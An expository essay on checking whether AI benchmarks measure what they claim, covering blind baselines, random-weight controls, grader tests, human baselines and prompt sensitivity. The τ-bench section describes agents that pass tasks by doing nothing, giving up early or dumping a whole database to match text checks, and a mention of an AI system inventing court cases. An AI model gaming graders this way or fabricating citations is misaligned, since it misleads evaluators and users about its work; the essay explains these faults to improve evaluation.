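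On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training by contrast lowered the score by 0.7 points, even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. GPT-4o probably answered those questions from general knowledge, which a team can't give a model by tuning it on similar questions.

The method also distinguished between two benchmarks that both looked safe in an ordinary blind test. The untrained text-only model scored 24.2 on MMStar, whose creators had removed questions that models could answer blind, and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

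Asadi and colleagues removed the images from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small text-only model on the public training questions. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and scored over 10% better than radiologists on average. A development team could therefore top the ReXVQA leaderboard with a system that never uses an X-ray.

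Even a trained blind model can miss a shortcut that needs both parts of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, so that A with B meant entailment and A with F meant contradiction. Neither word alone predicts the label, so a model that reads only one sentence gains nothing from them. A model that reads both can get every answer right from the code words without understanding either sentence.

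The real SNLI contains a similar pattern. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, closing 15% of the gap to perfect accuracy. For example, the word "camera" helped the model classify "the young boy is crying" as a contradiction. Many SNLI premises are photo captions about people smiling at the camera, so the cue works within the dataset, but using it isn't language understanding. A low blind score therefore rules out only the cues that the control tests for.

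### Models that could ignore the input but don't

A high blind score proves that a system could earn those points without the missing input, but not that a system given the full input fails to use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models with the full input ignore the context, using 600 edited examples. They chose items likely to contain cues, kept the sentence with the cue and rewrote the context so that the right label changed.

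In one original premise, a little girl walks an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis becomes true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction" and be wrong.

A RoBERTa language model trained on ordinary SNLI data got about 73% of the edited SNLI items right, so it was mostly using the premise. However, it scored 91% on the normal test and only 42% on items that the edit had changed from neutral to entailment. The cues seem to have lowered its accuracy on the edited items, although those items may also be harder for other reasons. The result shows that a model trained on flawed data can learn to use its whole input, but it covers only one model and two related datasets, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

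It is often impossible to tell from a single answer whether the model used the capability being tested. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point about images and instead compares a model's answers with and without the picture. If the answers match, the model may have ignored the picture, or the picture may have supported the answer it would have given anyway.

Models answer some questions correctly without the image by luck, so removing all such questions discards valid ones. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. Luck accounts for much of this loss. If three models guess independently on four-option questions, at least one will be right 58% of the time, so this rule would discard more than half of a benchmark even if every question required the image.

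They also report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, with the best model staying first and the other two swapping places. On the reduced MMMU-Pro, the new second-place model leads by about five questions out of 428. This is weak evidence that the original rankings were wrong.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, reduced the role of luck by having five models answer each question eight times without the image. They removed questions with an average accuracy above 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions, which eliminated 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. After they also filtered out very easy and faulty questions, the ranking of 27 models was almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.98). This supports Hardt's view that rankings can survive flaws in a benchmark. But the average scores of those 27 models ranged from 23% to 68%, while two versions of one system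 in an ablation study may differ by only a point or two.

Deleting questions can also create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all the SNLI contradictions containing "no" would make the word a sign that the label is something else. They suggest balancing such cues across the labels instead. If a team does delete questions, it is useful to compare the result with deleting the same number at random. Brown and colleagues did this after removing 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters. For one model, the filters increased the gap between scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas random deletion left it at 12.4 on average.

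### Blind controls for a gain

Evaluators can run the control on both versions of a system to see whether the part of the score earned without the tested capability distorts a comparison between them.

Brown and colleagues reported that the blind part of the score changed a lot when they fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video question-answering model, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates.

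| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |

Most of the gain in the first column also appears when the model is given no video, so a team that saw only that column would mistake it for a large improvement in spatial reasoning. Some of the gain probably does depend on the video. On the filtered version of VSI-Bench, fine-tuning added 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without, a difference of 5.7.

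Ye and colleagues applied the control during training instead of testing. They trained one copy of a small vision model on geometry problems with diagrams, and another on the same problems with every diagram replaced by a plain grey image. They then tested both copies with real diagrams. From a starting score of 17.5%, training with diagrams added 23.8 points and training with grey images added 12.5, or 52% of that gain. With a larger model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from training with diagrams.

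A blind test, which withholds the diagrams at test time, would not have exposed this. On that test, the model trained on grey pictures scored only 1.4 points higher than before training, so its gain seems to depend on seeing the diagrams, even though it had learned nothing from diagrams in training. Better answer formatting explains little of the gain, because the proportion was almost the same (51%) on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. The gain may be a real improvement at solving geometry problems, but it is poor evidence that training improved the model's visual perception.

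In longer training runs with real diagrams, the benchmark score rose from 17.5% to about 44% after 400 steps. Over the same period, success at finding a named point on a graph and reading its coordinates fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

That second measure has a built-in negative control. Each item is a pair of pictures with the same question but different answers, and the model must get both right. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero however well it guesses. Ye and colleagues also built training problems from such pairs, such as questions about the lowest point on a graph that don't name the point. Training on these problems raised a model's accuracy at finding the right point from 42.5% to 87.5%, while training with grey pictures produced almost none of that gain.

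### Random weights and random labels

Researchers who study how models work internally use the same control, but they remove what the model has learned instead of part of the question. If a method is meant to explain what a network has learned, its results should change when the network has learned nothing.

The standard example concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after its weights were randomised. A second test used a network trained on shuffled labels, which have no real connection to the images. According to a review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. Their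 maps could look convincing but be useless for explaining a network's mistakes.

The choice of images also affects this verdict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights, so it passed.

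Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, ideally one per concept. They are commonly scored by having another language model describe each feature, then checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. The paper found that these scores were often similar for trained language models and ones with random weights. Scores fell close to chance only when random noise replaced the words' representations. The features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, which makes them easy to describe but does not show what a model has learned.

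In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one component of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing a model's knowledge. If full training improves a score by only 0.03, a 0.01 gain from a new design is very weak evidence that the design is better.

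*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders from a trained model scored clearly higher than those from a model with random weights on most of its measures based on labelled data. But simple classifiers applied to a model's raw internal activity reached 84% accuracy with random weights and 94% with trained ones, so a reported 90% would sound impressive but be only six points above the random-weight score.

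### Agents that do nothing

The simplest negative control for a benchmark of AI agents is an agent that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried one on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

Some of the airline and retail tasks are deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent should look up the rules and refuse, leaving the booking database unchanged. The scoring program checks only whether the database has changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail ones. In WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, some tasks have no valid answer, and the language model that grades them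 accepted an empty reply as correct.

The GPT-4o agent may still be useful despite its 35% score, because the two agents may have passed different tasks. But the total is hard to interpret and risky to optimise. For example, if 38 of 100 tasks are impossible, an agent that completes 25 of the other 62 and correctly refuses 10 of the impossible ones scores 35. If a change makes it give up sooner, so that it completes only 20 tasks but leaves the database alone in 28 of the impossible ones, its score rises to 48. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would show that the agent was completing fewer tasks, and requiring it to give the correct reason for a refusal would remove most of the reward for giving up.

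Zhu and colleagues also describe an agent that prints the entire database without trying to solve the task. It passes a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail ones, because the scoring program only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply.

Zhu and colleagues reported these faults after assessing ten benchmarks with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on their own experience, a survey of best practices and previously reported problems. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that people might delegate to an agent, applies a later version of the checklist and includes a do-nothing agent, which sends one fixed reply and uses no tools. This agent passed none of the 397 tasks. That result rules out tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, but a scoring program that rejected everything would produce the same result. Evaluators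 therefore also need to check that the program accepts a solution they know to be correct.

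## Reference solutions and human baselines

A positive control is a test run whose correct result is known in advance. To check a grading program, the evaluator submits known right and wrong answers and looks at the verdicts. Both kinds are necessary, because a program that accepts everything will pass every right answer. For the pencil problem, whose answer is 18, the program should pass "18", "18 pencils" and "eighteen", and fail "16", "180" and an empty reply. The "180" catches a program that only searches for the digits 18.

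### A grader that changed what it was grading

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, built such checks for τ-bench, the customer-service simulation that Zhu and colleagues tested with a do-nothing agent. τ-bench's grading function compares the database at the end of a session with the one that a reference solution would have produced, and searches the agent's replies for required text.

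Three of Chen's eight checks use known answers:

- A session in which the agent does nothing must fail, and so must one in which it says the right words without changing the database.
- The reference solution must pass.
- A reply that uses an accepted alternative spelling of the required text must pass.

The other five check for side effects. For example, grading must leave the database unchanged, and the verdict must not depend on which session the evaluator grades first.

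To find out what these checks could detect, Chen made 21 faulty versions of the grader, each with one fault, and tried them on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and on a small artificial domain. Separate probes confirmed that the fault changed the grader's behaviour in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the checks caught 54 of these. A basic suite made from simplified versions of the same checks caught 34 of those 54. The 20 it missed were graders whose verdicts depended on the order of the sessions (nine), graders that didn't restore the database after a crash (six) and graders that rejected alternative spellings (five). The full suite took about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long to run as the basic one.

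The suite still missed graders that hide their own errors. It also couldn't detect a grader that accepts a required number inside a longer one, like "180" for "18", because it included no wrong answer of that kind. τ-bench's own text matching has this fault. Chen also designed all the faulty versions, so 54 out of 57 doesn't estimate how many unknown faults the suite would find.

The side-effect checks also detect a real fault in τ-bench. To work out the expected result, the grading function resets the database, runs the reference solution on it and leaves the result in place. The first verdict is unaffected, because the function records the agent's database before the reset. But Chen's own evaluation program graded each session a second time after the session ended. The grader was then comparing the reference solution with itself, so an agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed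 the database check.

Other users had already reported the side effect to τ-bench's developers. Chen measured how it affected the scores of 4,320 sessions by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a clean database.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
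| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third. It had led Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.3 points, a difference too small to be meaningful, but now trailed it by 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). The fault had inflated the scores and hidden a real difference between the two agents.

The reference solution passes whether or not the grader has this fault, so a team that submitted only correct answers would not have found it. τ-bench's own program uses the first verdict and avoids this error. A team that wraps a benchmark in its own code therefore has to run the checks on the two together. This isn't always possible. Chen could not apply the suite to a second agent benchmark, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the final state that the benchmark's reference solutions produce.

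### Planting defects for an AI judge

Open-ended work often has no reference solution, but an evaluator can still test a judge by damaging a good answer and checking that the judge prefers the original. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Proves You Wrong* with a language model that judges research proposals. For each of three kinds of defect, they took 20 cases and spoiled one part of the proposal, such as the measurement meant to settle the question. The judge compared each damaged proposal with the original in both orders, and it preferred the original in all 40 comparisons for each kind of defect.

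Those defects were obvious, so the researchers also tried subtler ones. They paired each with a sham edit, a similar change in wording that did no harm. The judge called every comparison with a sham edit a tie. It still preferred the originals to the proposals with subtle defects, though less consistently than it had with the obvious ones. Without the sham edits, the researchers could not have ruled out that the judge was penalising any rewritten text.

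### What a human baseline shows

A human baseline is the score that a described group of people gets on the benchmark's tasks under stated conditions. It shows that people can reach the right answer without having seen it, whereas a reference solution shows only that the grader accepts one right answer. The baseline also gives a rough idea of the highest realistic score.

Those two uses can require different numbers. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%. But on 94.0% of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the answer in the key. The average shows how well a typical chemist does, while the majority vote better indicates how many questions have an answer chemists can agree on.

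The pattern of errors supports this reading. On 414 questions, two or three of the chemists were wrong, and on 78% of those questions they chose different wrong answers. If the key had been wrong, they would more often have chosen the same alternative. One chemist scored 94.1% on questions from his own field, so specialisation probably accounts for much of the gap between 73% and 94%.

### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

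A human baseline can also test whether people with more of the target capability score higher. Psychologists call this a known-groups comparison. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire about attitudes to the church, which would be in serious doubt if churchgoers didn't score differently from other people. But some people attend without much enthusiasm, so a perfect split between the groups would suggest that the questionnaire measures attendance instead of attitude.

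GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in each question's field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web, spent over 35 minutes per question on average and could earn large bonuses. Guessing among four options gives 25%. Correcting for guessing leaves 53% for the experts and 12% for the others, so the questions require something that a skilled outsider can't look up in half an hour. The comparison doesn't show how much of that is knowledge and how much is reasoning, because a doctorate in the field brings both.

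In a quarter of the cases where experts disagreed with the answer key, they later explained how they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the experts' score to 74%, which leaves up to 26% of the questions open to doubt.

Leaderboards mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one did while the other made a clear mistake. A known-groups comparison on this subset would be circular, since the selection guarantees that the experts do well. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the experts' 65% and the non-experts' 34% next to models' Diamond scores, the best of which is 96.3%. But the experts' 65% comes from the full set, so the 31-point gap is between scores on different sets of questions.

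### Choices that change the human score

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a human baseline depends on how researchers collect it. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two answer options. Each of 120 people, 100 online and 20 in person, answered 240 questions. Participants saw an image for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing the image. The online participants first matched the size of a rectangle on the screen to a credit card, which let the researchers show images at the same physical size on every monitor.

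Another 33 people answered 192 of the questions with all the original options restored. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the online participants.

| Viewing condition | All 960 questions, two options | 192 questions, two options | Same 192, original options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief glimpse, question after | 66.9 | 59.2 | 41.1 |
| Brief glimpse, question first | 68.7 | 62.3 | 41.5 |
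| Unlimited time, question after | 75.8 | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| Unlimited time, question first | 81.0 | 73.6 | 57.8 |

The viewing condition changed the human score by 14 points overall and by 24 on one benchmark. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse and read the question afterwards, but only six beat the people in the best condition. The other seven of those 13 count as better or worse than humans depending on the viewing condition, which benchmark papers almost never report. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 such papers, about half of which had a human baseline, and only one gave a time limit.

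Restoring the original options lowered the best human score from 73.6% to 57.8%, mainly because guessing became harder. Chance fell from 50% to about 25%, and after correcting for guessing, the scores are 47% and 44%. Comparing people on one format with models on the other would therefore create a gap of about 16 points, mostly from the difference in chance scores.

The largest discrepancy was on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Its creators reported 98.95% for humans, while Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% in their best condition, even with only two answer options. Their participants couldn't zoom in, which probably explains most of the difference. V\* and two other benchmarks made up 30% of the questions but 76% of those that strong models got right and most people got wrong. Some of the models' apparent lead over people may therefore be due to screen size.

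Who should take the test for a human baseline depends on the claim it will support. For claims about human-level ability in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the models. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of experimental results, gave specialists questions in their own areas. They answered once unaided and again after reading background notes that the models could also receive. Comparing the two rounds helps separate what people already know from what they can do with the same information as the models.

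Some human baselines precisely measure a group that few readers will have in mind. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) used 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, with six students answering each of 1,737 questions. The sample is large and uniform, but beating this baseline does not show that a model outperforms psychiatrists.

Small samples are more common. *TASE* (2025), a test of how well models handle the characters and structure of text, relied on three native speakers per language, who answered 200 of the 1,000 questions for each task. Even if the 200 are a random sample, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Three people are also too few to show how much native speakers differ.

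Pay and effort also affect human baselines. GPQA's pay gave non-experts a reason to keep trying for half an hour. With a flat fee per question, many would probably have guessed and moved on, and the gap between experts and non-experts would have looked larger than it is.

Borrowing a baseline from earlier research saves money but can violate the requirement that people and models face the same items. *CogArena* (2026) gives AI agents versions of published psychology experiments and takes nearly all its human scores from the original studies. Its pictures for one visual recognition task are probably easier than the original photographs, so the borrowed baseline likely understates how well people would do on the new version and makes the agents look better by comparison than they are.

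### Do tests made for people work on models?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a score on a human test has its usual meaning only for the kind of people on whom psychologists calibrated it. They write the answer to question *i* as

X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*

where ξ is the trait, λ*ᵢ* is how strongly the answer depends on it, α*ᵢ* is a constant for that question and ε*ᵢ* is noise. To compare two groups, a researcher needs measurement invariance, which means that members of either group with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers. On the pencil problem, λ could be large for children, who have to work out the answer, and close to zero for a model that has memorised it. Equal scores would then mean different things.

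Human exams also leave out much that test-takers can be assumed to know. Someone who can pass a bar exam almost certainly knows that the cases cited in a court filing have to exist, so the exam has little need to test for it. Sühr and colleagues mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalise this objection in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. For instance, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept.

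"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The method also assumes that anyone who can define a concept can use it. That is reasonable for a rhyme scheme, but many people who can define the sunk-cost fallacy would miss it in a Reddit post.

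An older objection, made in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is that developers can study the problems in an intelligence test, work out the general solution themselves and write it into the program. The score then reflects the developers' intelligence. A team that optimises against a human exam can do the same thing one accepted change at a time.

The scores can still be useful. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on more questions of the same kind. Sühr and colleagues accept Hardt's argument that benchmarks can reliably rank models trained on the same data. An ablation study usually requires only a modest claim like these, since it doesn't need to credit either version of the system with human understanding. A team claiming that its system has become better at legal work can test the exam's assumptions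 directly, for instance by checking whether the cases the system cites exist.

Researchers can also run known-groups comparisons on models. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can control a model's training data, which nobody can do with a person. A team could train one copy of a model on material relevant to the target capability and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then see whether the benchmark separates them. Comparing a large model with a small one is less informative, because the large one will be better at almost everything.

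### When models outscore everyone

Expert baselines are expensive and don't stay useful for long. GPQA cost about $120,000 to build, with experts earning almost $100 an hour on average. By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the best model had scored 95.45%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models because there was too little room for improvement. The gap between experts and non-experts is still good evidence about what the questions require, but it can't help anyone choose between two systems that both score 95%.

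Sometimes a stronger human reference is available. A majority vote of several experts can be far more accurate than the average expert, as in *ChemExplain*, and giving people more time or better tools can also strengthen the reference. Planted defects also stay useful for longer than baselines, because someone can know that an answer is wrong without being able to produce a better one.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developers without a human baseline should explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or impractical, and provide another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. Earlier models are easy to test, and comparing scores shows whether a new model has improved, but not whether either model is good enough for a particular use. A benchmark can also do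 without an answer key. *UQ* (2025) tests models on questions that nobody has solved, so there is no published answer to memorise, and someone has to check each proposed solution on its merits.

Cronbach and Meehl describe how a measure can become more trusted than the human judgement that first supported it. People first had reason to trust thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Thermometers then gave more regular results than touch, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why. People now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch when the two disagree. A benchmark on which models outscore every expert could come to be trusted in the same way, but only if its scores keep predicting other results that people can check.

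## Rewording, reformatting and replacing the questions

A benchmark that measures the target capability should give nearly the same score when an evaluator changes something unrelated to that capability. Someone who can solve the pencil problem can still solve it when the prompt ends in "A:" instead of "Answer:", or when Mia buys eggs instead of pencils. An evaluator can therefore check the benchmark by altering the questions and retesting the same systems. How to interpret a change in the score depends on what the evaluator altered.

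| What changes | Example | What a lower score can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | "Question:" becomes "Q:", or the answer options swap places | The model or the grading program depends on the format |
| Surface details | Eggs come in boxes of 6, and Omar buys four boxes | The model had memorised the original, or the new numbers are harder |
| The whole problem | A new problem about passengers on a bus, with as many steps | Contamination, too much tuning on the old questions, or harder questions |

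In an ablation study, the gain matters more than the score, so researchers should run both versions of the system on the altered test. In the invented example, if the grading program also accepted "18 pencils", the eight-point gain from answer format would disappear and the two-point gain from better reasoning would remain.

A score that stays steady when the questions are reworded or reformatted is not enough by itself to validate a benchmark. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites Webson and Pavlick's 2022 finding that models could still perform well when the instructions were nonsense. As a negative control, a change that destroys the meaning of a task should lower the score.

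### Prompt wording and answer format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) altered only the layout of prompts for 53 tasks, varying capital letters, spacing, list numbering and the punctuation between a label and its text. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points. The largest gap reported was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

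Layout also affected which model won. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different layout. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is better because of a small difference in layout, such as a dash in place of a colon.

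Rewording has similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The paper also reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. Many multiple-choice evaluations take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than grading a written answer. Hua and colleagues tried 12 prompt templates with this method, then let the models write their answers and had another language model grade them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when graded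 by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When its written answers were graded, the standard deviation was half a point. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

This comparison changes two things, because the models now write an answer and the grader is more flexible. But the grader doesn't always need to be a language model. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the language-model judge's (0.96 for both).

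Some sensitivity remained on harder questions. For the same four models, the rank correlation on GPQA Diamond rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. People also checked Gemma-2's written answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Gemma-2 was either right on all 12 templates or wrong on all 12 for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. A model that is partly guessing may get a question right with one wording and wrong with another.

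### Are newer models still sensitive?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average drop in points under the most harmful alteration of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
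| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Newer models are still sensitive, though mostly to damaged text. Paraphrasing had little effect except on GPT-5, which fits Hua and colleagues' results. These figures probably overstate the typical effect, since the worst of several noisy results is low partly by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 also date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning. Letting Claude reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced its average drop under three word-level alterations only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

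It is debatable whether adding typos changes the capability being tested. Human and AI reviewers checked samples of the altered questions and found that in 99.8% of cases all the information needed to answer was still there, but typos can still make a question harder to read. A chatbot that serves hurried customers needs to cope with typos, whereas in a test of physics knowledge any effect they have on the score is an artefact.

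A single alteration changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts even one swap between two nearly equal models, so the rank correlations are more informative. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left the correlations at 0.87 to 0.91, roughly what two swaps between neighbours would produce. When the prompt contained no worked examples, adding quotation marks or blank lines around it lowered them to between 0.63 and 0.67, which is as much reordering as when the best model falls to fourth place.

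Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between versions of the same question

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in every wording, 20 wrong in every wording, and the other 20 right in half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 20 unstable questions contribute 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is 24% of the total. In the real tests, this share was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Besides sensitivity to wording, the share includes any randomness in the model's output, because the researchers ran each version only once. Guessing also raises it, because a model that guesses will get some versions right and others wrong.

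Some format changes alter the task itself. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares matched multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of each question. Removing the four options from a multiple-choice question eliminates the chance of a lucky guess and requires the model to produce the answer instead of recognising it. A lower score on the open-ended version is therefore a sign of a fault only if the benchmark's users had assumed that the two formats measure the same thing.

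### Choosing a set-up for an ablation

Teams often choose training data for a large model by training small models on each candidate dataset and comparing their scores. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* how much such a comparison can depend on the evaluation set-up. They scored six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data on the same benchmark in two reasonable ways. The two rankings ordered 12 of the 15 pairs differently. The dataset MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other.

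These were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. One set-up gave the model a question and measured the probability it assigned to the full text of each answer. The other also listed the answers as lettered options and measured the probability it assigned to each letter. Small base models often haven't learned how lettered options work, so the second set-up partly tests whether they have. The set-ups also differed in how they combined scores across tasks and in whether they counted correct answers or used the probability of the correct answer.

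Qian and colleagues compared evaluation set-ups using 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages. They looked for scores that rise during training, are well above chance, and rank the models consistently across checkpoints. The probability of the correct answer did better than the alternatives in 93% of comparisons. A rise in that probability from 10% to 30% doesn't change accuracy unless the correct answer overtakes the others, so counting correct answers hides early progress. With three larger models, the probability did better in only 63% of comparisons, and lettered options became more useful. Including five worked examples in the prompt and using more than one prompt wording helped at both sizes.

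The researchers had no independent way to know which set-up was right. They acknowledge that a set-up can meet all three criteria and still measure something narrow. Their method finds set-ups that give a clear and steady signal, which is evidence of reliability more than validity. It is still useful to choose a set-up by such criteria before comparing the versions in an ablation, because a team that tries several set-ups afterwards can usually find one that favours the change it likes.

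### New names and numbers

Changing the details of a problem can expose a model that has memorised the original. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then making 50 versions of each. They added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring whole-number answers. They reviewed ten samples from each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

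Scores varied across the 50 sets of 100 questions, with a gap between best and worst of over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues criticised the statistics behind this conclusion in 2025. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of four points. Across 50 sets of 100 questions, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is about 18 points. Real templates differ in difficulty, which narrows the range somewhat, but gaps of 12 and 15 points are still no larger than one would expect from a model that makes occasional slips.

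The lower averages are harder to dismiss. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was above the average score on the variants, often by more than a standard deviation. Contamination would explain this, but so would easier numbers in the original questions. Easier numbers would raise every model's original score, so the 21 results are not independent evidence of contamination. To guard against this, Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original ranges and checked that the models could still do arithmetic accurately within them. GPT-4o's drop was negligible, so even in 2024 the effect was not universal.

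In the same study, the researchers also made problems harder on purpose. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. A harder version reduces the rate again after 25 minutes, and another adds a discount on large bills. Scores fell as the researchers added such clauses, but people's scores would fall too, so the drop doesn't show that the original benchmark was faulty.

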